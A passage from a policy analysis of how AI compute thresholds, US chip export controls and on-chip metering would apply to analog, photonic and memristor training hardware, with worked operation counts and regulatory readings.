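Under this wording, a developer using GPUs would calculate the same total as before. Only developers who choose unconventional hardware would be less certain of their totals. The added uncertainty is small for an optical weighted sum, because each weight in use represents one multiplication and one addition. It is also manageable for parallel updates in a memristor array, because each weight receives one product of input and error.

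Operations are much harder to count in equilibrium propagation. The circuit settles into a stable state, and the law would have to specify which digital calculation that settling replaces. A regulator could count one multiply-accumulate for each resistor, or count the operations in every step of a digital simulation that reaches the same state. If the simulation takes 1,000 steps, the second total is about a thousand times the first. No general definition will remove that ambiguity, so the statute would need to authorise an agency to publish conversion rules for particular kinds of hardware.

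New York may already have part of this power. Section 1429 of the RAISE Act lets the responsible office adopt rules to implement the law, which would include a rule explaining an undefined technical term. A developer could still challenge such a rule in court as going beyond the statute's words. SB 1047 would have gone further by letting a state agency determine the quantity of compute from 2027.

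A legislature could also protect developers who estimate honestly. The RAISE Act excuses false statements about risk if the developer made them in good faith and they were reasonable at the time. A similar defence for estimates of analog compute would make a vague definition less unfair, but it would also make the threshold harder to enforce when the developer and regulator disagree about the method.

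## Counting the operations of an analog training run

If a law covers analog arithmetic, the developer still has to estimate how many operations the training run used. The most detailed official instructions are in an annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which gives two methods. The first is based on the hardware and requires a peak speed, which a passive optical device may not have. The second is based on the model and its data, and for a model trained by backpropagation it gives the same total on an analog machine as on GPUs. The hardest case is a circuit that produces its gradients by settling into a stable state, because there is no agreement on which operations the settling replaces.

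### The Commission's estimation rules

The guidelines are not binding, but the European Commission will base its enforcement on them, according to its *General FAQ*. The Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. The official download page, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), is dated 18 July 2025. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) gives two conflicting later dates for such guidelines, 28 April and 18 July 2026, but describes the same criterion as the 2025 text. The later dates are probably mistakes rather than evidence of a revision.

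Under the guidelines, a model trained with more than 10²³ FLOP normally counts as general-purpose if it can generate language, or images or video from text. Analog hardware could reach this threshold much sooner than the systemic-risk threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. At peak speed, about 177 of Lightmatter's photonic processors could perform 10²³ operations in 100 days, if they could do all the arithmetic of training.

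For the lower threshold, a developer must count the compute that directly contributes to updating the weights. For the higher threshold, the developer must count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, including the forward passes that generate private synthetic data, even data the developer later discards. Developers may leave out evaluations, failed experiments, the training of a teacher model whose outputs train a smaller one, and the recomputation of intermediate values to save memory.

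The hardware-based count is

C = N × L × H × U,

where N is the number of chips, L the time they run in seconds, H their peak speed in FLOP/s and U the share of that speed they achieve. In one of the annex's examples, an image model took 200,000 hours of A100 time. With a peak of 300 trillion FLOP/s and 50 per cent utilisation, that makes

200,000 × 3,600 × (3 × 10¹⁴) × 0.5 ≈ 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP.

The text refers to "GPUs or other hardware units", so the formula can cover photonic processors. The architecture-based count multiplies the number of passes through the network by the operations in each pass. For large dense transformers, the European Commission accepts the approximation of six operations per weight per token.

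Developers may use any method that, in their best judgement, is accurate to within 30 per cent of the figure they report. They must document the method, their assumptions and the uncertainty. An honest estimate of 9 × 10²⁴ is therefore acceptable even if the true figure is 1.1 × 10²⁵, which is above the threshold.

All operations count equally, whatever their numerical precision, so nobody has to settle the difficult question of how many bits a noisy analog current is equivalent to. Erben and colleagues, in their study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, report that a model trained with 32-bit numbers performs only marginally better than one trained with the same number of operations on 16-bit numbers.

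They treat much cruder arithmetic differently. For BitNet, a type of language model with one-bit weights, they suggest that the multiplier could fall from 6 to as little as 0.16, because BitNet's arithmetic uses about 38 times less energy. They present this as counting the operations performed, but the adjustment reflects energy use rather than the number of operations. Lightmatter's processor uses about 1.7 times as much energy per operation as an H100, so the same conversion would raise its multiplier from 6 to about 10. Weighting all operations equally would keep it at 6, whatever the chip's efficiency.

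### Counting from the model and its data

The photonic network that Ashtiani and colleagues trained at Nokia Bell Labs had 24 weights. In the harder of its two tasks, it went through 50 training points 40 times. With points in place of tokens, the architecture-based count is

6 × 24 × 50 × 40 = 288,000 operations.

A closer count stays within 30 per cent of the formula's 288,000, even though the formula was designed for networks billions of times larger. Sixteen of the weights are in the first layer, which does not have to pass errors further back, so they take four operations each instead of six. That lowers the total to 224,000. If the microcontroller updated the weights after every point, the updates would add 48 operations each time and raise the total to 320,000. The developer can calculate all these figures without measuring the light, because the microcontroller already holds the weights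 and the training points.

Now take a dense transformer with 100 billion weights and 20 trillion training tokens, and suppose that analog arrays could train it by backpropagation. The count is

6 × 10¹¹ × (2 × 10¹³) = 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations,

which is above the European threshold. The same model trained on GPUs has exactly the same count, since neither the number of weights nor the number of tokens depends on the hardware. If the developer moved the backward pass from GPUs to optics halfway through, the total would still be 1.2 × 10²⁵.

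The approximation's errors affect both kinds of hardware equally. For Llama 3.1 405B, Erben and colleagues compare its 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations with 4.06 × 10²⁵ from a detailed calculation that includes attention, a difference of about 6 per cent. The gap grows with context length, and the Commission's safeguard against it is weak because any frontier model passes the test. The Commission accepts the approximation if the number of weights is much larger than a twelfth of the number of tokens in the context.

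Multiplying parameters by examples undercounts the operations in networks that reuse their weights. The simulated chip in *Photonic convolutional neural network with pre-trained in situ training* has 1,796 adjustable parameters but performs 249,480 multiply-accumulates per image, partly because it applies the same small filters to one patch of the image after another. Counting two operations per multiply-accumulate gives 498,960 operations for a forward pass, while counting two per parameter gives 3,592, which is 139 times too low. Counting multiply-accumulates, as one would for a convolutional network on a GPU, avoids this error.

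Light in an interferometer mesh has a phase as well as an amplitude, so each signal is a complex number, in effect a pair of ordinary numbers. Multiplying two complex numbers and adding the product to a running sum takes four ordinary multiplications and four additions, or eight operations instead of the two needed for ordinary numbers. If all 249,480 multiply-accumulates are complex, the count for the chip quadruples. That difference far exceeds the 30 per cent margin, but a one-line convention would remove it. The most natural convention is to count eight operations wherever the network uses both numbers in the pair, since a digital computer running the same network would have to perform all eight.

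### Peak speed without a datasheet

Erben and colleagues recommend the hardware-based method for regulation. It is simple, works for any training technique and lets developers keep their model designs secret. For analog hardware, the architecture-based method is better because the hardware-based one relies on a peak speed.

A passive optical element has no clock. An array of 1,000 by 1,000 attenuators multiplies whatever light passes through it, and it keeps multiplying the same input for as long as the laser stays on. One can define a speed by counting each new set of inputs once. The peak then depends on how quickly the surrounding electronics can change the inputs. With modulators that switch a billion times per second, the array's peak is

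2 × 10⁶ × 10⁹ = 2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second.

With modulators ten times as fast, the same attenuators have a peak of 2 × 10¹⁶.

The developer can use any definition of peak speed, provided that it measures utilisation against the same definition, because the formula multiplies the two. Suppose the training run feeds in 100 million sets of inputs per second. Utilisation is then 10 per cent of the lower peak or 1 per cent of the higher one, and in both cases the array performs 2 × 10¹⁴ operations per second.

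It is hard to estimate the operations in an analog training run from its running time if the utilisation has to be assumed. With GPUs, an outsider can assume 40 per cent and be roughly right, but analog experiments have no such usual value. The memristor run by Renaudineau and colleagues took six and a half hours, and a GPU simulated it in 11 seconds, so its running time is almost no guide to the amount of arithmetic it performed.

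To measure utilisation, the developer has to know how many operations each pass through the network involves. Multiplying that number by the number of passes already gives the architecture-based count. On analog hardware, the first method therefore repeats the second with extra steps, and the developer loses an independent check. For digital models, estimates from the two methods typically agree to within a factor of two, according to Erben and colleagues.

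In clusters that mix several types of chip, adding up a separate total for each type avoids an error that averaging can introduce. The annex allows developers to multiply a weighted average of the chips' peak speeds by an average utilisation. Suppose a cluster has 1,000 H100s running at 40 per cent of peak and 1,000 Lightmatter processors running at 10 per cent. The average peak is 527 trillion operations per second and the average utilisation is 25 per cent, which gives 2.6 × 10¹⁷ operations per second for the cluster. Calculating each group separately gives 4.0 × 10¹⁷. The averaged figure is about a third too low because the faster chips also have the higher utilisation.

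### Training without a backward pass

The European Commission's general formula for neural networks multiplies the number of forward passes by the operations in a "full pass", which is a forward and a backward pass together. Perturbation training, however, has only forward passes.

The simulated photonic network shows what can go wrong. After its digital training, it goes through 500 steps of perturbation training. Each step tests eight random changes to the parameters, with two forward passes for each, so there are 16 forward passes per step. Each pass covers a batch of 128 images. The network therefore processes

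500 × 16 × 128 = 1,024,000 images.

Four ways of counting the same work give very different totals:

| Method | Operations |
|---|---|
| Six per parameter per image, with 128 images per step | 6.9 × 10⁸ |
| Six per multiply-accumulate per image, with 128 images per step | 9.6 × 10¹⁰ |
| Two per multiply-accumulate in every forward pass | 5.1 × 10¹¹ |
| Six per multiply-accumulate in every forward pass | 1.5 × 10¹² |

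The highest of the four totals is more than 2,000 times the lowest. Only the third, 5.1 × 10¹¹ operations, matches what the network does. The network runs forward about a million times, and each multiply-accumulate counts as two operations. The first two methods treat each step as a single round of backpropagation, and the last adds a backward pass that never takes place.

The guidelines don't prevent a developer from using the right figure. The Commission basically instructs developers to use the model's architecture to estimate the number of operations performed, and it presents its formula as an example for networks trained with forward and backward passes. Erben and colleagues already make a similar adjustment to the multiplier. They count four operations instead of six for each weight that is frozen during training, because the computer doesn't calculate gradients for those weights.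 The multiplier of six therefore doesn't suit training without a backward pass, but the developer can solve this problem by counting the passes.

For this network, the choice hardly affects the total for the whole run. The digital training went through the 60,000 images of the standard MNIST training set 100 times, which makes

6 × 249,480 × 60,000 × 100 ≈ 9.0 × 10¹² operations.

The perturbation steps add less than 6 per cent to this. Even a poor estimate of them would leave the total within the 30 per cent margin. But the margin is meant for uncertainty, so a developer would still have to estimate the analog part.

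### Noise and repeated measurements

Analog arithmetic is noisy. A developer can compensate by measuring more often or by training for longer, and these affect the operation count differently.

Suppose an array reads each product four times and averages the results, which halves the random error. A digital computer would calculate the product once. The annex does not mention this case, and its general rules provide reasons both for and against counting the extra readings. The extra readings contribute to the model's capabilities, which is a reason to count them. But they only make an existing result more precise, and precision does not affect the Commission's count. On balance, the four readings should count as one multiplication. Otherwise, a noisy array that needs four readings would have four times the count of a precise one that trains the same network on the same data.

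The 16 passes of the photonic network are not repetitions of this kind, because the eight random changes are all different. Each pair of passes provides new information about the gradient, and a digital computer using the same method would also have to run all 16.

Perturbation training may need many more passes than that. *Photonic convolutional neural network with pre-trained in situ training* gives a signal-to-noise ratio of about 0.022 for the gradient from a single random change. Averaging over n changes improves the ratio by the square root of n, so eight changes raise it only to about 0.06. To make the signal as strong as the noise would take

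(1 / 0.022)² ≈ 2,070 changes,

or about 4,100 forward passes. Changing the parameters one at a time would take 3,592. The ratio comes from small batches near the end of digital training, when gradients are weak, so it is a pessimistic guide to the rest of a run. Still, it explains why the network's designers use perturbation only for the final corrections.

A developer may also accept the noise and train on more data, which raises the architecture-based count because that count includes every training example. If the 100-billion-weight transformer needed 40 trillion tokens instead of 20 trillion to reach the same ability on analog hardware, its count would be 2.4 × 10²⁵ instead of 1.2 × 10²⁵. The count is correct, but it makes the model look more capable than it is. Inefficient training on GPUs has the same effect, and nobody regards that as a counting error.

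### Circuits that settle

In equilibrium propagation, a resistor network settles twice for each training example instead of running a forward and a backward pass. One could count the operations in three ways. The first treats each settling as a forward pass with two operations per resistor, so the two settlings take four. Calculating the gradient from the resistor's voltages in the two settled states takes another four (two squarings, a subtraction and a scaling), and adding it to the batch total takes one, for a total of nine per resistor per example. The second method counts the operations backpropagation would need in a conventional network of the same size, which gives six. The third counts the operations in a digital simulation, which gives 4,000 if each settling takes 1,000 steps with two operations per resistor in each step.

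For a circuit with 100 billion resistors and 10 trillion training examples, these multipliers give totals of 9 × 10²⁴, 6 × 10²⁴ and 4 × 10²⁷ operations. The first two are below the European threshold, and the third is 400 times the threshold.

The third total is also unstable, because it depends on how accurate the simulation has to be. If two equal resistors are connected in series between a 4-volt source and ground, the point between them settles at 2 volts. A program that starts from zero and halves the remaining gap at each step reaches 1 volt, then 1.5, then 1.75. It takes 10 steps to come within 0.1 per cent of the answer and 20 to come within 0.0001 per cent. The count doubles even though the circuit does the same thing in both cases.

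The photonic network illustrates how much computing time simulating a physical device can take. An A100 running at its 16-bit peak could perform the 9.0 × 10¹² operations of the digital training in about 0.03 seconds. The training took 4.7 hours, presumably largely because the software tracked the light through the whole chip using high-precision complex numbers. Almost all of that work went into simulating the hardware, and a regulator could learn little about the trained model from it.

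The architecture-based method fails here because the architecture alone doesn't determine which multiplier to use. A regulator would have to choose one, since the difference between six and nine operations per resistor per example exceeds the 30 per cent margin and two careful developers could otherwise disagree. Nine is the most defensible choice because it is fixed in advance and reflects the two settlings that the training method requires. It is still a convention, and nobody has trained a large enough circuit to show whether nine of these operations produce as much ability as nine on a GPU.

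### Three possible units

These disputes stem from a choice between three units. A regulator could count physical events in the device, the operations a digital computer would perform to carry out the same training procedure, or the operations a GPU would need to produce an equally capable model.

Physical events are the most literal unit but the least useful, because the total depends heavily on which event is counted. Lightmatter's processor uses 1.6 watts of light to perform 65.5 trillion operations per second, or about 2.4 × 10⁻¹⁴ joules of light per operation. A photon of the infrared light common in such chips has an energy of about 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules, so each operation uses nearly 200,000 photons. If the event is a signal entering or leaving one of the processor's 128 by 128 cores, there are 256 events for 32,768 operations, or one event for every 128 operations. The two totals differ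 by a factor of more than 20 million. Developers could also lower a photon count by using weaker lasers, without doing any less computation.

The other two units give the same count only when analog training works as well as digital training. The table applies all three units to the transformer with 100 billion weights and 20 trillion tokens. It assumes memristor arrays of 1,000 by 1,000 weights, with one signal at the array's edge for every 1,000 operations. The second row assumes that noise makes the data half as useful. The third assumes 16 forward passes per token and a model no better than backpropagation would produce from 1 per cent of the data. These penalties are illustrative, because nobody has measured them at this scale.

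| Training method | Signals at the edges of the arrays | Operations in the same procedure run digitally | GPU operations for equal capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation, no penalty | 1.2 × 10²² | 1.2 × 10²⁵ | 1.2 × 10²⁵ |
| Backpropagation with noise | 1.2 × 10²² | 1.2 × 10²⁵ | 6 × 10²⁴ |
| Perturbation training | 6.4 × 10²² | 6.4 × 10²⁵ | 1.2 × 10²³ |

None of these three runs comes near the threshold of 10²⁵ operations when counted by signals. All three exceed it when counted by the operations a digital computer would need to run the same procedure, but only the first does when counted by the operations a digital computer would need to reach the same capability.

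The capability unit is attractive because thresholds exist to find capable models and, as Epoch AI argues, compute has become a weaker indicator of capability. But a developer could not calculate it before training, when the reporting duty may already apply. It would also change over time. If better algorithms halved the compute a GPU needs to reach a given ability, the figure for the noisy model in the table would fall from 6 × 10²⁴ to 3 × 10²⁴ without any change to the model. Erben and colleagues describe a related problem with models that help train other models. Researchers have no reliable way to convert the resulting gain in ability into an amount of compute, even when they can measure the gain.

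The best measure of an analog training run is therefore the number of operations the same procedure would take on digital hardware. Developers already count these operations for GPU runs. For analog backpropagation, the count depends only on the network, the data and the number of passes, all of which the developer plans in advance. Equilibrium propagation still needs a convention for counting operations, which a regulator can write.

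The main error with this unit is that it overstates how capable a noisy model is, but European law lets developers contest this. A developer whose model crosses the threshold must notify the European Commission, but may argue in the notification that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones. If the Commission accepts the argument, the extra obligations no longer apply.

The choice of unit could affect fine-tuning before anyone trains a frontier model on analog hardware. Under the guidelines, a company that modifies another company's model becomes responsible for it as a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Suppose the original developer trained the model with backpropagation, at six operations per weight per token, and a second company adapts it to a photonic chip by perturbation, which takes 16 forward passes and therefore 32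 operations per weight per token. The second company would reach the one-third threshold with a sixteenth as many tokens as the original training run, even if it were only correcting for flaws in its own chip.

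## Whether chip export controls reach analog and photonic processors

The main US control on AI chips, entry 3A090 of the Commerce Control List, covers circuits with "digital processing units" and probably does not count analog arithmetic. Lightmatter's photonic processor is likely too slow for the entry even if its optical arithmetic counts. But an older entry, 4A004, names neural and optical computers and has no speed threshold, so exporters may already need a licence to ship some of this hardware to China.

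Export controls matter for compute thresholds and chip metering because licensing leaves a record of who received which chips, and because proposals for chip meters usually concern chips listed by the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). The controls do not regulate training directly, and a US developer can buy chips at home without an export licence. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) allows some chips to go to China after case-by-case review. The exporter must name remote users in China and certain other countries, and an independent US laboratory must test a sample from every shipment. Unlisted processors can be exported without this review, disclosure or testing.

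### What entry 3A090 covers

The entry scores each chip by its total processing performance (TPP), which is its peak speed in trillions of operations per second times the bit length of the operation. An NVIDIA H100 scores 989 × 16 ≈ 15,800. For chips with lower scores, the entry also uses performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of certain parts of the chip. eCFR's *The Commerce Control List*, from the online edition of US federal regulations, gives these thresholds as of August 2026:

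| Paragraph | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a.1 | 4,800 or more | Any |
| 3A090.a.2 | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b.1 | 2,400 to below 4,800 | 1.6 to below 5.92 |
| 3A090.b.2 | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to below 5.92 |

Chips below 4,800 are exempt if their makers neither design nor market them for data centres, which would exempt most laboratory devices.

BIS's rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November. It formally rescinds the worldwide licence requirement of the Biden-era AI Diffusion Rule, which the government never enforced. It also adds Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil to the destinations that need a licence. Its summary lists no change to the performance thresholds.

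### An analog core among digital circuits

The export control entry covers circuits "having one or more digital processing units having either of the following", and then gives the thresholds. Nearly every analog accelerator has digital circuits around its analog core, so the word "digital" does not automatically exclude it. On a narrow reading, however, the digital units themselves must reach a threshold. A photonic processor's digital circuits mostly rescale numbers and control the optics, so their score would be low.

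On a broad reading, a single digital unit brings the chip within the entry, and every processing unit on the chip then counts toward its score. The definition of TPP supports this reading because it adds up performance "over all processing units on the integrated circuit", without the word "digital". It also describes the basic operation only as D = A × B + C, which an optical core can also perform.

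Note 3 to the entry fits the broad reading but doesn't require it. The note lists neural processors, in-memory processors and accelerators among the covered circuits, but some in-memory processors are fully digital, with ordinary logic placed beside the memory cells, so the note makes sense even if analog arithmetic never counts. It also refers to another list of examples that includes "optical integrated circuits", but that list names types of integrated circuit whether or not they contain a digital processing unit.

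The entry's history favours the narrow reading. When BIS created 3A090 in October 2022, one paragraph expressly covered analog units, multiplying their speed by 8 instead of by a bit length. The accompanying notes named memristors and photonics as examples. A year later, BIS (2023) replaced that paragraph and the three around it with simpler ones that mention only digital units. A court could reasonably conclude that BIS knew how to cover analog chips and stopped doing so.

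BIS may not have intended that result, since it described the new paragraphs as a simplification, in a rule meant to expand the controls. Its stated aim was to keep China from using advanced chips to train AI models for weapons and surveillance, and a capable photonic processor would train those models just as well. The narrow reading is still somewhat stronger, because the wording changed and exporters should be able to rely on it. The August 2026 text of 3A090 does not contain the words "analog" or "photonic", so a cautious exporter would ask BIS for an official classification.

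### The bit length of an analog multiplication

If analog arithmetic does count, someone has to give it a bit length. The formula is

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length,

where MacTOPS is the peak number of multiply-accumulates per second, in trillions, each worth two operations. A chip reaches 4,800 with 600 trillion operations per second at 8 bits or 300 trillion at 16 bits.

The bit length is that of the larger input to the multiplication. This makes it easier to determine for analog hardware, because noise in the result does not affect it. In most photonic systems, both inputs start as digital numbers that pass through converters, and the converters' resolution gives a natural bit length.

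Noise may make a 10-bit converter only as accurate as an ideal 8-bit one. The list's entry for analog-to-digital converters nonetheless uses the number of output bits and expressly ignores the "effective" number. Using nominal bits for analog multiplication would be consistent with that entry.

A memristor's conductance is harder to score because it never has to exist as a digital number. One could count the levels it can hold. The IBM devices that Falcone and colleagues measured could be set to 35 levels, slightly more than 5 bits. But the input voltage usually comes from a converter, and if the converter has more bits than the memristor, the converter's resolution determines the score.

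For Lightmatter's processor, the highest plausible bit length is the 16 bits that the company advertises. That gives

65.5 × 16 = 1,048,

well below the 1,600 at which the entry begins. With 8 bits, the score is 524. The processor is therefore outside 3A090 on either reading, provided that Lightmatter counts a multiply-accumulate as two operations. If it counts one, the score doubles to 2,096, and performance density decides the outcome.

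The choice between the broad and narrow readings would matter for larger processors. With the 512 by 512 cores that Lightmatter's team considers possible, a package would score about 1,050 × 16 = 16,800, slightly more than an H100. At 5 bits it would still score 5,250. The broad reading would cover this processor, but the narrow one probably would not.

Memristor arrays could reach the threshold at a smaller size. Gokmen and Vlasov calculated that a 4,096 by 4,096 array could update all its weights in 20 nanoseconds. Each update multiplies an input by an error and adds the product to the old weight, which is exactly D = A × B + C. The peak speed is

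(4,096 × 4,096) / (20 × 10⁻⁹) ≈ 8.4 × 10¹⁴ multiply-accumulates per second,

or 839 MacTOPS. At 4 bits, roughly what their ten pulse slots can express, the score is 2 × 839 × 4 ≈ 6,700. A single array would exceed the highest threshold, even if it spent most of its time on slower steps, because TPP uses the theoretical peak. Nobody has built such an array, but this shows how quickly the score grows when every weight works at once.

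### Performance density and older manufacturing processes

Performance density counts only the area of logic chips made with non-planar transistors. A planar transistor carries current through a flat channel at the surface of the silicon, while a non-planar one has a channel that stands up as a fin or is surrounded by the gate that switches it. The non-planar design allows much smaller circuits, but optical components are too large to benefit, so manufacturers can make photonic chips with older planar processes.

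Lightmatter's processor again illustrates the calculation. Suppose that its score is the doubled 2,096, and that its electronic control chips use non-planar transistors and cover about as much area as its photonic cores, 1,400 square millimetres. Its performance density is then

2,096 / 1,400 ≈ 1.5,

and it stays outside the entry, which requires at least 3.2 at that score. The control chips would have to cover less than 655 square millimetres for the processor to qualify.

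Leaving out the photonic area can also put a package under stricter controls. For example, a hypothetical data-centre package has a TPP of 3,200 and is made up of 1,400 square millimetres of photonic chips and a 400-square-millimetre non-planar control chip. If analog arithmetic counts, its performance density is 3,200 / 400 = 8, and it falls under the stricter paragraph, 3A090.a. If the photonic area also counted, the density would be about 1.8 and the package would fall under 3A090.b.

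If the control chip were planar as well, the applicable area would be zero and the density undefined. The sensible interpretation is that only paragraph a.1, which has no density test, could then apply, so the package would be outside the entry until its TPP reached 4,800. This rule suits digital chips, because older processes cannot pack much digital performance into a package. A photonic chip gets its speed from the optics, so the age of its process is a poor guide to its performance.

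Controls on chip factories have the same limitation. The law firm Holland & Knight (2024) reports that BIS defines "advanced-node" logic as chips that have non-planar transistors or are made at 16/14 nanometres or below. Photonic chips made with older processes do not fit that definition, so factories that make only such chips would not count as advanced-node producers.

The entry also scores each chip separately, no matter how many a buyer orders. The 17,700 Lightmatter processors needed for a 100-day run at the European threshold would have a combined TPP of 18.5 million. The November rule, by contrast, adds up the chips in a data centre. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), it requires a licence for chips destined for a data centre that gives companies headquartered in China and other arms-embargoed countries access to more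 than 12 million TPP. That is equivalent to about 760 H100s. But the control covers only items that meet the thresholds in 3A090 or the related computer entries, so 17,700 processors below those thresholds would not trigger it.

### The presumption about advanced chips

A manufacturer may not know what a customer's chip can do. To help chip factories and packaging companies comply with the controls, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) therefore requires them to presume that certain advanced logic chips fall under 3A090.a and are meant for data centres.

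The presumption applies to logic chips made at 16/14 nanometres or below, or with non-planar transistors. The August text gives manufacturers three ways to overcome it:

- A designer that BIS has approved, or that qualifies as "authorized", attests that the chip's TPP and performance density are below the thresholds.
- The factory packages the chip itself, outside China and other arms-embargoed destinations, and attests that the package has fewer than 30 billion transistors.
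- An approved packaging company attests to the same transistor count.

For packages without high-bandwidth memory, the transistor limit rises to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029.

This test could catch a hybrid photonic package even if its optical arithmetic does not count toward TPP. Lightmatter's processor has 50 billion transistors, which exceeds all of these limits, and having that many in one package suggests that its control chips use an advanced process. If they do, the factory must presume that the product falls under 3A090.a, and only an attestation from a qualifying designer can overcome the presumption. Such a designer could attest to the score of 1,048, but if the designer did not qualify, the factory would still need a licence, however slow the processor was.

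Manufacturers can estimate the transistor count by multiplying a chip's area by the most transistors the process can fit in a square millimetre. At 100 million per square millimetre, a 300-square-millimetre control chip reaches 30 billion. If a designer put optics and electronics on the same chip, as Ashtiani and colleagues suggest for their training device, this method would count the optical area as if it were full of transistors. In borderline cases, the manufacturer may instead estimate the count from the design file, which would give a much lower figure.

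The November rule gives designers in places where advanced chips require a licence fewer ways to overcome the presumption. Elsewhere, most designers can still qualify as authorized without applying for approval. BIS's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved the end date for this from 13 April to 31 December 2026. After that, a designer must have applied for approval to be authorized, and it keeps that status for only 180 days after applying.

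However, the presumption binds only the factory and the packaging company, and a purely photonic chip made with an older planar process does not trigger it. The presumption therefore applies to photonic computing mainly through the digital chips that control it. This is useful as long as fast photonic processors need advanced control chips.

### Neural and optical computers under entry 4A004

Entry 4A004 covers systolic array computers, neural computers and optical computers, whatever their speed, and components specially designed for them. Exports to destinations in the second national-security column of the Commerce Country Chart, which include China, require a licence. An exception allows shipments worth up to $5,000 to eligible countries. Machines that also meet the performance thresholds for advanced AI computers face further restrictions.

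The entry defines a neural computer as a device "designed or modified to mimic the behavior of a neuron" or a group of neurons. Its distinguishing feature is a "hardware capability to modulate the weights and numbers of the interconnections" among many computing components "based on previous data".

A memristor array trained in place fits this description well. Its weights are physical connections between rows and columns, and pulses derived from the training data change them. A GPU fits less well because software changes numbers in its memory while the wiring stays the same. An exporter could object that training changes the strength of the array's connections but not their number. This objection is not very persuasive, because setting a memristor to its lowest conductance nearly disconnects it.

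An optical computer is one "designed or modified to use light to represent data" whose "computational logic elements are based on directly coupled optical devices". The optical table that Spall and colleagues built fits this definition most clearly, because light passes from the weights through the rubidium vapour to the next layer without being converted to an electronic signal. The Nokia chip fits less clearly, because light carries signals from the hidden units directly to the output weights, but electronics handle the sums in between. Lightmatter's processor is the weakest match, because digital circuits process the results after each optical multiplication.

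The phrase "logic elements" is also hard to apply to photonic hardware, because an optical attenuator multiplies but performs no logic in the digital sense. If the phrase means only digital gates made with light, the entry excludes every photonic system described here. A broader meaning is more plausible, because the same entry covers neural computers, whose components need not be digital.

The entry's use of the word "computers" also leaves room for argument. An exporter might say that a bare chip belongs with the integrated circuits in another part of the list. BIS could reply that 4A004 includes specially designed components. Overall, the table shows how the two entries would probably apply:

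| Hardware | 3A090, counting only digital units | 3A090, counting analog units | 4A004 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lightmatter's present processor | Outside | Outside on likely assumptions | Uncertain, as an optical computer |
| Four 512 by 512 photonic cores | Probably outside | Covered | Uncertain, as an optical computer |
| Memristor array trained in place, 4,096 by 4,096 | Probably outside | Covered | Probably covered, as a neural computer |
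| Optical table with a non-linear vapour | Outside | Outside | Probably covered, as an optical computer |

Hardware that trains in its own physics is the hardest to count under compute thresholds, but it has the best chance of falling under 4A004. The Wassenaar Arrangement, through which about forty countries coordinate controls on arms and dual-use goods, lists the same three kinds of computer under item 4.A.4, and the EU's control list follows it. Entry 3A090 began as a US measure without an international counterpart. The relevant definition in 4A004 depends on resemblance to neurons and includes no measure of performance, so it could cover a 24-weight laboratory chip while leaving doubt about whether it covers a data-centre processor. BIS would need to clarify the definition before relying on it to control large-scale training.

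### Foundries, lasers, converters and memory

If export controls do not list the finished processor, authorities could still control what goes into it, including photonic chips from commercial manufacturers such as GlobalFoundries, Tower Semiconductor and TSMC. These companies' photonic chips mostly serve optical communication, and making them does not require the most advanced equipment. China also has state-backed research into making optical chips. Controls on factories outside China could delay a Chinese photonic processor, but they would be much less effective than controls on factories for advanced digital chips.

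Lasers are an even weaker control point, because telecommunications networks and data centres use them in large numbers. The control list covers optical circuits designed for signal processing, at any speed, if they contain a laser, a light detector and waveguides (channels that guide light). Many silicon photonic chips do not meet all three conditions because they take their light from a separate laser.

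Export controls already cover fast converters. An analog-to-digital converter sold separately is controlled if it exceeds 1.3 billion samples per second with 8 or 9 bits, 600 million with 10 or 11, or 400 million with 12 or 13. The photonic systems that Zhu and colleagues simulated ran at 5 billion cycles per second with 8-bit numbers, so their output converters would be covered if they sampled at that rate. The digital-to-analog converters at the input would not be covered, because the controls on that type start at 10 bits.

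Lightmatter's cells each complete 500 million or 1 billion multiplications per second, depending on how the company counts. An 8-bit output converter running at either speed is not export-controlled. Most multi-channel converters are also classified by the speed of their fastest channel rather than the combined speed of all channels. A memristor array with thousands of slow converters could therefore do a great deal of arithmetic without any controlled converters.

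Memory is a better control point, because photonic processors have to fetch most of a large model's weights from electronic memory. Exporters need a licence to send China the high-bandwidth memory covered by entry 3A090.c, which means stacks of memory chips that deliver more than 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make most of the world's supply, so governments have few producers to watch.

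The memory control does not apply when the memory shares a package with a logic chip and the package's main function is processing. This exception rarely matters for a GPU, because its own TPP usually brings it under 3A090. A photonic processor with a low TPP, or one whose analog arithmetic does not count toward TPP, could contain the same memory without falling under any paragraph of 3A090. The presumption about advanced chips may still apply to it if its control chip uses an advanced process, and the memory would make it ineligible for the higher transistor limits.

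BIS could also list analog processors directly. Its *Commerce Control List Additions and Revisions* (2024) created new entries for quantum and other emerging technologies to match controls in partner countries. The bureau could start from its 2022 paragraph, which set the bit length at 8 and so avoided most of the argument about precision. US law lets BIS make such changes without prior notice or public comment, so it could close this gap much faster than a legislature could rewrite a compute threshold.

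## Metering on the chip and monitoring of the data centre

Meters could cover most photonic training hardware, because digital electronics still supply its data and weights and collect its results. Memristor arrays that train in place are harder to meter. A counter can record each use of an array, but the best-known way to check a developer's account of a training run is to repeat part of the run, and noisy devices never repeat it exactly.

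So far, these meters exist mostly as designs. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) rates 20 ways of monitoring, verifying or restricting the use of AI hardware and puts on-chip metering among those that still need research and development. The EU, the United States and Britain rely on compute figures that developers report themselves, and Ansari finds that none of the three has an independent technical way to check those figures.

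### The Chip Security Act and location checks

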